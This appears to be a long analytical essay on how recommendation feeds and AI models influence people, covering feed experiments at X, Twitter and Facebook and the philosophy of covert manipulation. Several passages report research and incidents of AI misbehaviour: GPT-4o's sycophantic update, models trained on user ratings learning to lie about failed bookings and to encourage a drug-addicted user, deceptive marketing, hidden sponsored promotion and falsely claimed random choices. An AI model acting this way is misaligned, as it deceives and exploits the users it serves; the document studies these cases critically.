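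X's engineers probably don't know the strategy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions are moving "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers". He doesn't work at X and is judging from the kind of model it uses, but X's own documentation supports him. If engineers no longer specify what makes a post relevant, they can't find out by rereading their code. In Burrell's terms, X reduced the secrecy during 2026, but the opacity that comes from scale remained.

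The code also doesn't show how the feed affects its readers. But Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?* discusses an experiment suggesting that the feed can influence their attitudes on certain political issues.

### Twitter's study of political amplification

Five years earlier, the same company had measured an effect of its ranking but could not explain it. When Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the old one, which showed posts newest first. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2021), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, used this group as a baseline. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

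They took tweets by elected politicians in seven countries and compared how many people in each group came across them. If $r_{\text{ranked}}$ and $r_{\text{chron}}$ are the shares of the two groups that a party's tweets reached, the party's amplification is

$$A = \frac{r_{\text{ranked}}}{r_{\text{chron}}} - 1$$

An amplification of zero means that the ranking made no difference to a party's reach, and 100 percent means that the ranking doubled it. In every country except Germany, the ranked timeline amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals.

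Because Twitter assigned users at random, the result is good evidence that the ranked timeline caused the difference in reach, but it does not show what in the ranking was responsible. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, said the company did not know why the pattern occurred, and that this was a much harder question because it depended on how people and the platform interact. Conservative politicians might have written tweets that drew more replies, or their followers might have used the site differently. Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that the ranking favoured parties on the far left or far right over moderate ones, which counts against the explanation that it rewarded extreme politics.

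This is ignorance of the cause, even though Twitter did look. The researchers measured the contents of people's timelines but not whether anyone's political views changed as a result, so the study also left Twitter ignorant of any such effect.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 was different, because a fairly ordinary test might have prevented it. On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

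OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains updates to its models. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves.

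The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

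Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

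The A/B tests were a weak check for flattery. They recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on these measures.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the rollout. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

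OpenAI missed the sycophancy mainly because it didn't look for it. The sycophancy was visible in the model's answers, and the company had reason to suspect it. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" rather than pleading ignorance, and said it would add sycophancy tests to its review process.

OpenAI was less sure about the cause. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, in a fuller account, it added the interaction between several changes as a cause, and called this an early assessment. The account describes how the model behaved but does not measure the effects on users, such as how many acted on an impulse that the model had encouraged. OpenAI may have known no more about those effects than its users did.

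### Training a model on users' approval

Some months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment on what training on users' ratings might produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the conversations with especially good ratings and avoid those with especially bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

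The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings: therapy-like talk, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking setting, for example, the reservation tool returned an error that users could not see, and users gave poor ratings when told about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

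Not everyone would realistically reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit, so the researchers divided users in the therapy setting into two groups. "Gameable" users approved when the model endorsed what they wanted to do, however harmful, while the others approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while treating the other 98 percent appropriately. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) gives the example of Pedro, a user addicted to methamphetamine and worried about losing his job, whom the model told that he needed a small hit to get through the week.

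Training led to this because of the ratings. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98 percent of users, and encouraging no one would lose the approval of the other 2 percent, so the model had to tell the two groups apart to do well with both. It could do so because the background information about gameable users implied that they depended on the therapist and were easily convinced. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when they did not tell the model that these users were gullible.

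Standard tests missed the change. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original. Rarity is only a small part of the explanation. If 2 percent of real conversations contained blatant harm, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

However, even a very large benchmark could reveal nothing if none of its questions came from someone like Pedro. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting outputs on the kind of conversations used in training, which only the developer can do.

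A developer who watched only the average rating and the benchmarks would not know the model's strategy, but missing something as blatant as the advice to Pedro would be another failure to look. Subtler cases are harder to classify. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model in the booking setting stopped lying about reservations but learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring. The automated judges often failed to recognise this kind of behaviour as harmful, so a developer who had made a reasonable effort to look could still miss the strategy.

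As another remedy, the researchers mixed in standard safety data, in some runs as much as 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, which made the problem harder to see. The reasoning that the model wrote out before answering was not a reliable guide either. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

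Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the results don't depend on one small model. Williams and colleagues cite some related evidence from real people. In a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback learned to convince people that wrong answers were right.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. This behaviour appeared even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

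Williams and colleagues designed the gameable users themselves, which is the main weakness of the targeting result. They knew from the start who was vulnerable and what to look for, which a company with real customers would not. Nobody knows what share of real users resemble Pedro. Running the same experiment to find out would mean letting a model encourage real people with addictions to use drugs.

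## Influence that shows only in population averages

Anyone who reads the conversation with Pedro can see that the model gave him bad advice, but the evening feed leaves no such record. The feed may make its viewers gloomier on average, even though no single line-up looks harmful and no single viewer looks changed. This is population-level influence, a change in a group's average or distribution that nobody can trace to particular members.

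### Individual and average effects

Statisticians define an effect on a person by comparing two potential outcomes. Take a survey question about the economy, and score agreement with a gloomy statement as 1 and disagreement as 0. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the answer that person $i$ would give after a winter with the evening feed, and $Y_i(0)$ the answer the same person would give after the same winter without it. The individual effect is

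$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

The feed's effect on a person is 1 if the feed makes them agree, −1 if it stops them from agreeing, and 0 if they would have given the same answer without the feed.

A viewer who watched the feed can report $Y_i(1)$, her outcome that winter. Neither she nor the company can observe $Y_i(0)$, the outcome she would have had that winter without the feed.

She could compare her answers before and after the winter, but fuel prices may have risen or her brother may have lost his job. She could also give up the feed next winter, but conditions will be different then, and she will have already spent a winter with the feed. Switching back and forth many times works better for effects that wear off quickly. Someone who suspects that coffee keeps her awake can alternate for a few weeks and compare the nights, though she still learns an average over many nights. The method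 fails if last month's videos still affect this month's mood.

The average effect over $N$ people is

$$\bar{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big)$$

The average effect also depends on outcomes that nobody observes, but an experiment can estimate it. If the company randomly chooses who gets the feed, the two groups will be similar in every other respect, including how many of their brothers lose their jobs. The answers of the group without the feed then show roughly what the other group would have said without it. This comparison works for whole groups, but it doesn't show what any particular viewer would have said without the feed.

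The notation assumes that a person's answer depends only on her own feed. If gloomy viewers talk to their neighbours, some people in the other group will become gloomier too, and the experiment will probably underestimate the total effect.

### Half a percentage point

Suppose ten million people use the evening feed. Without it, 50.0 percent of them would agree that the economy will get worse next year, and with it 50.5 percent do. That is a net change of 50,000 answers. Suppose too that these percentages are exact, with no sampling error.

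If the feed only ever pushes people towards agreement, the ten million users fall into three groups.

| Group | Number of users |
|---|---|
| Would agree with or without the feed | 5,000,000 |
| Agree only because of the feed | 50,000 |
| Would disagree with or without the feed | 4,950,000 |

The probability that the feed changed the answer of a user who agrees is then

$$\frac{0.005}{0.505} \approx 0.0099$$

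or about 1 percent. Her answer is the same as that of the hundred or so other people for each person the feed changed, and she may have equally good reasons for it. A user who disagrees is in a clearer position, because on this assumption the feed cannot have changed her answer.

But the assumption may be false. Stories about layoffs could depress some viewers and make others feel that their own jobs are safe by comparison. If the feed turned 550,000 people towards agreement and 500,000 away from it, the totals would be the same, but the probability that the feed caused a given user's agreement would be $550{,}000/5{,}050{,}000$, or about 11 percent. In the most extreme case, everyone who would have disagreed now agrees, and all but 50,000 of those who would have agreed now disagree. The probability is then 99 percent. That case is implausible, but the two percentages alone are compatible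 with any figure from 1 to 99 percent.

A yes-or-no question can also miss small changes in outlook. The feed might make everyone slightly gloomier, in which case only people who were almost undecided would change their answers. If outlooks follow a bell curve, shifting everyone's by only about 0.0125 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ) would raise agreement from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. The 50,000 changed answers could therefore come from a large effect on a few people or a tiny effect on all ten million.

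### Small shifts and large samples

Small average effects are hard to detect because people differ so much to begin with. To compare two equal groups, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

people in each, where $d$ is the shift in standard deviations. The two $z$ values come from the bell curve and depend on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (5 percent significance) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). For a shift of 0.02 standard deviations,

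$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

Halving the shift quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The change from 50.0 to 50.5 percent is a shift of 0.01 standard deviations in the answers, so detecting it would take about 157,000 people per group. A viewer could not notice it by comparing experiences with her friends. Most university researchers could not afford the study, but a company with ten million users has enough people to run it.

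In a January 2012 experiment, Facebook found shifts of 0.02 standard deviations. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the experiment in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week, they changed the feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being left out whenever a person loaded the feed. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. In each of the four groups, about 155,000 people posted something that week.

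People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effects. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network without people's awareness. But they measured mood indirectly, by counting words, and a person may write more cheerfully to fit in with friends without feeling any better.

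According to Sunstein's *Manipulation*, the experiment caused widespread alarm because people saw that a platform could manipulate its users' feelings if it wanted to. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

In the experiment, Facebook's researchers chose the intervention, wrote the rule for it and knew exactly which users received it, but they could not have told any of those users whether it had changed what she wrote. The influence didn't depend on an opaque learned model, so machine learning isn't the only source of ignorance about individual effects. A developer who understood a ranking model perfectly would still not know its effects on individual users.

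### Images altered by a few shades

An influence can be weak even when someone has aimed it precisely. Someone who adjusts a picture's pixels in the right way can make an image classifier (a neural network that labels pictures) label an elephant as a clock, although people still see an elephant, perhaps with a little noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people.

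In one of their experiments, 389 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same original. The researchers had altered one so that networks would rate it as more like a cat, for example, and the other so that networks would rate it as more like a truck. Participants could look for as long as they liked before choosing the more cat-like picture, even if both showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. In other rounds they chose the more truck-like one, which let the researchers check that people were responding to the question and not just picking the clearer image.

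When the alterations changed pixels by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the picture that the alteration favoured 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose that picture 85 percent of the time. If the alteration never pushes people away from the favoured picture, the calculation used for the evening feed gives $0.02/0.52$, or about a 4 percent chance that the alteration caused any given choice of that picture.

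Veerabadran and colleagues knew the value of every pixel they had changed, but it was less clear how the changes influenced people. They think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, and they found that people responded more to alterations that followed edges. Nobody could use this to explain why one picture of an omelette looked more like a cat to a given person. Someone who inspected the pixels for an hour would hardly be better able to tell whether they had affected her.

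Judging pictures of omelettes is very different from forming opinions. The participants had to choose between nearly identical pictures with nothing else to guide them, and they made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that such changes could make a face look more trustworthy, but they did not test it. Their experiments do show that an influence can be reliable across a group yet too weak to matter much in any one choice.

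### Switching X's feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far on how a learned feed affects political opinion. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, the researchers paid active users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on one of two randomly assigned feeds. One was the ranked "For You" feed, and the other was the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Of the participants, 4,965 completed the final survey.

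About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested both switching the ranking on for people who hadn't been using it and switching it off for people who had.

Switching the ranking on shifted people's political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. These users became more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also used X more. Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much warmer they felt towards their own party than the other.

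The estimate for switching on the algorithmic feed is less precise than one based on all 4,965 participants would be, because only about 1,200 of them started on the chronological feed. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the true shift could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly double it.

We can infer more about individuals when an effect is larger. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 19.6 percent of those who stayed on it called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed. If the ranking only ever moved people towards that view, about one in five of the switchers who held it would not have held it otherwise. That is far more than the 1 percent in the evening-feed example, although the margin of error is wide. Even so, a switcher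 who held this view could not tell whether the ranking had led her to it.

Gauthier and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. The ranked version had about 20 percent more conservative posts and about 3 percent more liberal posts. It also had more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched away from it kept following the accounts they already followed.

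This helps explain why the two changes had such different results. The ranking introduces people to accounts, and those accounts keep appearing in the chronological feed after the ranking is gone. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) describes the asymmetry as very surprising at first. Nobody could have predicted the asymmetry from X's published code, because it depends on what users do with the posts they see.

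Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default, for example by wanting more control, and therefore react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but could not adjust for personality. The shift also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this. Knowing a user's party would improve a guess about whether the feed had affected her, but the guess would still be based on a group average.

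The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted the shift. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. The posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, which fits his explanation. But Gauthier and colleagues say such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and a deliberately biased feed could produce the same figures.

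### The earlier null result at Meta

A larger research project had seemed to show that feed algorithms do not affect political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move consenting users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The researchers expected this to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

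Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8 percent in Facebook feeds and uncivil posts fell by 43 percent, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Both were rare to begin with, at about 3 percent of the feed. People also spent much less time on the platforms. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

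The two studies are consistent. The Meta researchers only switched ranking off, and on X that had no effect on political attitudes either. Switching ranking on didn't change polarisation on X, and polarisation was one of the main outcomes the Meta researchers measured. Facebook may have shifted users' opinions on particular policies when it first introduced ranking years earlier, or it may not have. We can't tell which from an experiment that begins with people who have used a ranked feed for years.

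The individual effect is also ambiguous, because "without the system" could mean that a person stops using it today or that she never used it. If the feed has already changed whom she follows, stopping today won't undo its influence. A user of X might go back to the chronological feed for two months and notice no change in her opinions, but the evidence from X suggests that this wouldn't show the ranking had never affected them.

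### Performative power

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) propose a measure of how much a platform could influence its users, regardless of how much it has done so already. They developed it for competition policy, where the usual measures of market power depend on prices and a clearly defined market, and online platforms often lack both.

Number the users from 1 to $N$. Let $z_i$ be some data about user $i$ as things stand, for example how many hours she spends watching a certain kind of video. Let $z_i(f)$ be what the data would be if the firm took action $f$, such as deploying a different ranking model. The average distance by which this action would move users is

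$$D(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z_i,\, z_i(f))\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, since a user's response may be partly a matter of chance. The firm's performative power $P$ is the largest $D(f)$ that it could achieve with any action open to it (strictly, the supremum, or least upper bound).

Pushes in opposite directions do not cancel out in the average distance, because distances are never negative. If the evening feed turned 550,000 people out of ten million towards agreement and 500,000 away, the average effect would be half a percentage point, but the average distance would be 10.5 percentage points, because 1,050,000 people changed their answers. An experiment that measures only the average effect cannot determine the average distance, but it can provide a lower bound, because the average distance is always at least as large as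 the average effect.

Hardt and colleagues use this to get a number from an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per appearance by 0.0048, from a base of about 0.023. The search engine could therefore increase an advert's clicks by about 21 percent by swapping two adverts, and its performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048. The calculation assumes that the adverts one person sees do not affect what another person clicks on. This is reasonable for search adverts but doubtful for a social network, where users read each other's reactions.

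An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the firm's goal, how the firm optimises for it, or whether it succeeds. An outside researcher could therefore establish that a feed changes its users' behaviour by at least a certain amount, even if nobody, including the engineers, knew how. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, adds that the measure can be used in advance to judge what a platform could do, or afterwards to measure the effect of what it did.

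But performative power doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The tutoring program that teaches pupils mathematics would have a lot of it. Hardt and colleagues say that power and harm are separate concepts, and that inferring harm from power takes further argument. The definition also doesn't depend on whether users know about the influence.

### Whether an average shift manipulates anybody

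Manipulation happens to individual people. If the evening feed's effect shows only in an average, and nobody can name a viewer it made gloomier, it may seem that the feed has manipulated nobody in particular.

Part of this objection is mistaken, because the average effect can't be above zero unless some individual effects are. If the feed increases the number of people who agree with the gloomy statement by 50,000, it has changed the answers of at least 50,000 people. Similarly, if a contaminated food causes fifty extra cases of a common illness, it has made at least fifty people ill, even if no doctor can tell those patients from the others.

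A defender of the objection could reply that people often make up their answers to survey questions on the spot, so there may be no fact about what a given viewer would have said without the feed, only a probability. Suppose the feed raises each viewer's chance of agreeing from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. Then there is no viewer whose answer it definitely changed. But on this account the feed has still influenced all ten million viewers slightly, instead of influencing 50,000 decisively.

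The objection is stronger if it is about the word "manipulated". A shift of half a percentage point shows that the feed influenced people, but it doesn't show that the feed exploited their weaknesses or bypassed their judgment. Some of the 50,000 may have learned from the feed that a large local employer was closing, and changed their minds for a good reason. To call the influence manipulation, we would need to know more about how it worked, or use a definition that doesn't depend on how it worked.

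Averages also limit what full awareness could include. If $K$ contains the effect on a particular viewer, no experiment could reveal it, however much the company spent. An experiment could only give the odds. For example, a viewer who agrees with the statement might learn that there is a 1 percent chance the feed changed her answer. She could disapprove of having been exposed to that chance, though other viewers might feel differently, but this is different from disapproving of a change she knows took place.

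### Wrongs to individuals and power over populations

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar use "automated influence" to mean the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and target them with attempts to shape their behaviour. They argue that critics have concentrated too much on what it does to each user. They distinguish interactional objections, which rest on claims that individuals have about how others treat them, from structural objections, which concern both the distribution of power, knowledge and resources in a society and harms that are minor for each person but serious in total.

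They consider the interactional objection to manipulation fairly weak for most users, because targeted advertising seldom changes what a given person does, and the stakes are usually low when it does. But they think people whose feeds have badly distorted their view of the world have a serious complaint of their own.

Benn and Lazar think the structural objection is stronger because of what they call stochastic manipulation, which has a low probability of changing any particular person's behaviour but a significant effect on the group. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. They are most troubled that a few people can have this much power over a population. They add that such influence can damage democracy even when it doesn't work, because citizens who believe that others are under someone's control stop taking them seriously in debate. The companies know how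 effective their influence is, while the public has to guess. Benn and Lazar compare this to a contaminant in the water supply that only one private company can test for.

Benn and Lazar also argue that a low chance of success makes manipulation less of a wrong to the individual. Manipulating someone is wrong partly because it shows disrespect, so a failed attempt is not much less wrong than a successful one with the same odds. If low odds did not reduce the wrong, a failed attempt that had little chance of success would be almost as wrong as a manipulation that was certain to work, which they find implausible.

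This argument is about people who try to manipulate others, so it doesn't quite fit the evening feed, where nobody is trying to make anyone gloomy. Benn and Lazar also accept that the damage to a person's autonomy does not depend on how likely it was. If the feed bypassed the judgment of some of the 50,000, each of them lost as much as if the effect had been certain. Those people may have a good complaint, but none of them can show that they were affected. The structural objection avoids this problem because it requires only facts about the population, which researchers can establish by experiment.

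Shared ignorance weakens the structural objection in one respect, because a company that doesn't know its feed makes people gloomy can't use the gloom to swing an election. But its choice of ranking model still affects the mood of a large population without asking anyone, and it is often the only party that could run an experiment large enough to detect the effect. Power is still concentrated in the company, even though nobody is directing it towards a goal.

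Benn and Lazar do not think individual consent can solve a problem of this kind, since no one has a personal right to a particular average mood or election result. They think societies have to decide such matters collectively, but admit it is hard to say who should enforce the decision, because giving the job to platforms or governments would add to the power of institutions that already have too much.

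## Whether covertness is undefined when nobody knows the mechanism

If a company doesn't know that its feed makes people gloomy, it isn't hiding this from viewers, but they know no more about it than if it were. Whether the feed's influence counts as covert depends partly on whether something can be hidden when nobody has hidden it.

### Hiding without a hider

An AI system's influence can be covert in one sense even when nobody knows the mechanism, just as a reef can be hidden from a ship's crew although nobody hid it. In another sense, covert influence requires a person to hide the mechanism, and that person would have to know about it.

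Writers on manipulation use both senses. *SHAPE* describes the core of secrecy as an "information asymmetry", in which the influencer has more information than the person influenced. If users and developers are equally ignorant of a mechanism, there is no asymmetry and so no secrecy about it. Susser and colleagues define covert influence only in terms of the affected person's awareness, so by their definition the gloom is hidden. Klenk, who rejects the covertness thesis, points out that under such a definition someone could be manipulated by a covert influence that nobody meant to hide. This seems wrong to Klenk, who therefore reads the thesis as requiring hiding that is both intentional and successful.

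According to *SHAPE*, secrecy may be wrong because it breaks an implicit promise to be open or betrays someone's trust. Neither objection applies when nobody knew there was anything to disclose, but other objections remain. A hidden attempt at influence also tends to escape rational scrutiny, and viewers won't scrutinise a feed's influence more closely just because its engineers are unaware of it too. *SHAPE* also cites a duty to take care not to cause false beliefs in others, which a careless company could breach without knowing anything about its feed's effects.

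An asymmetry can also exist for one fact and not for another. Before Twitter published its study of political amplification, the company knew about the effect and its users did not. The effect was secret in *SHAPE*'s sense, but the cause was not, because nobody knew it. By the same definition, the gloom in the evening feed would become secret on the day an engineer discovered it and told no one, although nothing would change for the viewers that day. That seems right for judging the company, which begins to conceal something at that point, but wrong for judging the viewers' situation. A company could also avoid secrecy by never looking for its system's effects.

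In other cases someone clearly does know. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested language models that were told to promote sponsored products and, in one condition, to hide that they were doing so. Whoever writes an instruction to hide the promotion knows about it, even if the customer doesn't. In every condition that involved persuasion, the models influenced participants much more often than participants noticed.

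*Value Leakage* (2026) describes an intermediate case. In a task about choosing activities, the models' own preferences biased their choices. In many examples, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would deliberately select one of the options, then suggested to the user that the selection was entirely random. Replies to users almost never disclosed the bias. Perhaps nobody knew about any particular biased choice when the model made it, but a developer could have found out by reading the log of its reasoning, which the evening feed's ranking model does not produce.

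People may intuitively assume that somebody is behind any manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post by Steven Byrnes, suggests that we see a person as manipulated when we trace their action back to someone else's free will rather than their own. If we trace the gloom back this way, we find engineers who wanted longer viewing but no one who wanted gloom. Byrnes thinks this picture is mistaken because everyone's desires have earlier causes, and he suspects that manipulation has no precise definition useful for building safe AI.

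If an influence counted as covert whenever the affected person was unaware of it or of how it works, regardless of what anyone else knows, nearly every opaque system would be covert, including the tutoring program. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who helps with your operation. You may not notice what the nurse does, but nobody would call it manipulation.

The counterfactual-disapproval test seems to avoid both problems. It doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism, and it doesn't flag the tutoring program or the nurse, because people wouldn't mind if they knew. But it does require $K$, the description of what a fully aware person would know.

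### The argument in steps

The case that covertness is undefined under shared ignorance goes as follows.

1. The test has a verdict only relative to a description $K$ of the influence.
2. $K$ must be something a person could grasp, because disapproval is a reaction to something one has understood.
3. When neither users nor developers know the mechanism, no graspable description of it is available.
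4. The test therefore has no verdict, and there is no answer to whether the influence is covert.

The first premise is hard to deny, since viewers may already know the feed's aim and still know nothing of its effect. The second is plausible, but we can relax it. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) requires that a better-informed version of a person's reasonable advice about what to want be justifiable in principle, if not to the person herself then to someone she has good reason to trust. If we allow the same here, a viewer needn't follow the statistics as long as a trustworthy expert could. This alone doesn't rescue the test, because under shared ignorance the experts don't know the mechanism either.

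Most of the dispute is about the word "available" in the third premise. It could mean that nobody has a graspable description yet, or that there isn't one. Shared ignorance guarantees only that nobody has one yet, which is a much weaker claim. Depending on how we understand the gap, there are four diagnoses of what has happened to the verdict:

- It exists, but nobody knows it.
- It is indeterminate, because several true descriptions would draw different reactions.
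- It rests on an impossible supposition, because nobody could be fully aware in the required sense.
- It is available after all, because a coarser description is enough.

The evening feed can illustrate all of them, because it can be described in several ways. A description *by weights* lists the ranking model's parameters and the arithmetic that turns a viewing history into a line-up. A description *by content pattern* might be that the feed tends to end the evening with a story about layoffs. A description *by measured effect* might be that, in a randomised experiment, the feed raised the share of people who expect the economy to get worse from 50.0 to 50.5 percent.

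### A verdict that exists but nobody knows

A realist about mechanisms will object to this argument that something can be true without anyone knowing it. Scurvy had a definite cause before anyone had heard of vitamin C. Similarly, something in the ranking produces the gloom, and there may be a fact about how a viewer would react if she learned what it was. If an unopened letter contains news of a friend's death, it is already true that the recipient would be upset if she knew the news.

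This is convincing for the content pattern. If the feed does end evening sessions with stories about layoffs, it did so before anyone checked. If a viewer would object on being told, the influence is already covert, even if no engineer has found the pattern. The same is true of the effect an experiment would measure, even if nobody has run the experiment.

The reply is that whether people disapprove of something depends on how they think of it. Oedipus was content to be married to Jocasta but horrified to be married to his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Even if we knew every fact about the marriage, we couldn't tell how he felt about it without knowing which facts he had in mind. The letter is a good example for the realist because it is already in words, so the obvious way to learn what it contains is to read it. The ranking model isn't in words, so someone would have to choose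 how to describe what it does, and a viewer might react to one description and not to another.

How far this reply succeeds depends on the role disapproval plays in the test. An analogy by the philosopher David Enoch, discussed in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), illustrates this. Charging your watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to improve the watch, since whatever it showed would be right.

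Hypothetical disapproval might be evidence of some independent fact, such as that the feed bypasses people's judgment. In that case, the influence is still either covert or not when nobody knows the mechanism, but we can't use disapproval to tell which. Alternatively, the disapproval might be what makes the influence covert. Then, if it is unsettled how the viewer would react, it is also unsettled whether the influence is covert. The test as formulated is of the second kind, because it defines covertness by what the person would disapprove of. A realist who wants a verdict in every case needs to say what independent fact the disapproval is evidence of, and could then test for that fact directly.

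### True descriptions that draw different reactions

Suppose a viewer hears that the feed tends to end the evening with a story about layoffs, and objects. On another occasion she hears that it ends with the kind of video that people like her most often watch to the end, which lately has meant news about jobs, and she doesn't mind. Both descriptions are true and she understands both, but her reaction depends on which one she hears. The same problem arises with the measured effect, which sounds negligible as "half a percentage point" but not as "50,000 people". A description of the system's weights would draw no objection from her.

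We could tell her everything we know, but somebody would still choose the order and emphasis, and decide what to leave out. *How much can value learning be disentangled* raises a related difficulty for AI systems. We need to define how manipulation differs from explanation before we can rule it out, even for a well-meaning system meant only to inform people. The disapproval test was supposed to help us recognise one mark of manipulation, but if "fully aware" means "informed without manipulation", we need part of that definition before we can apply the test.

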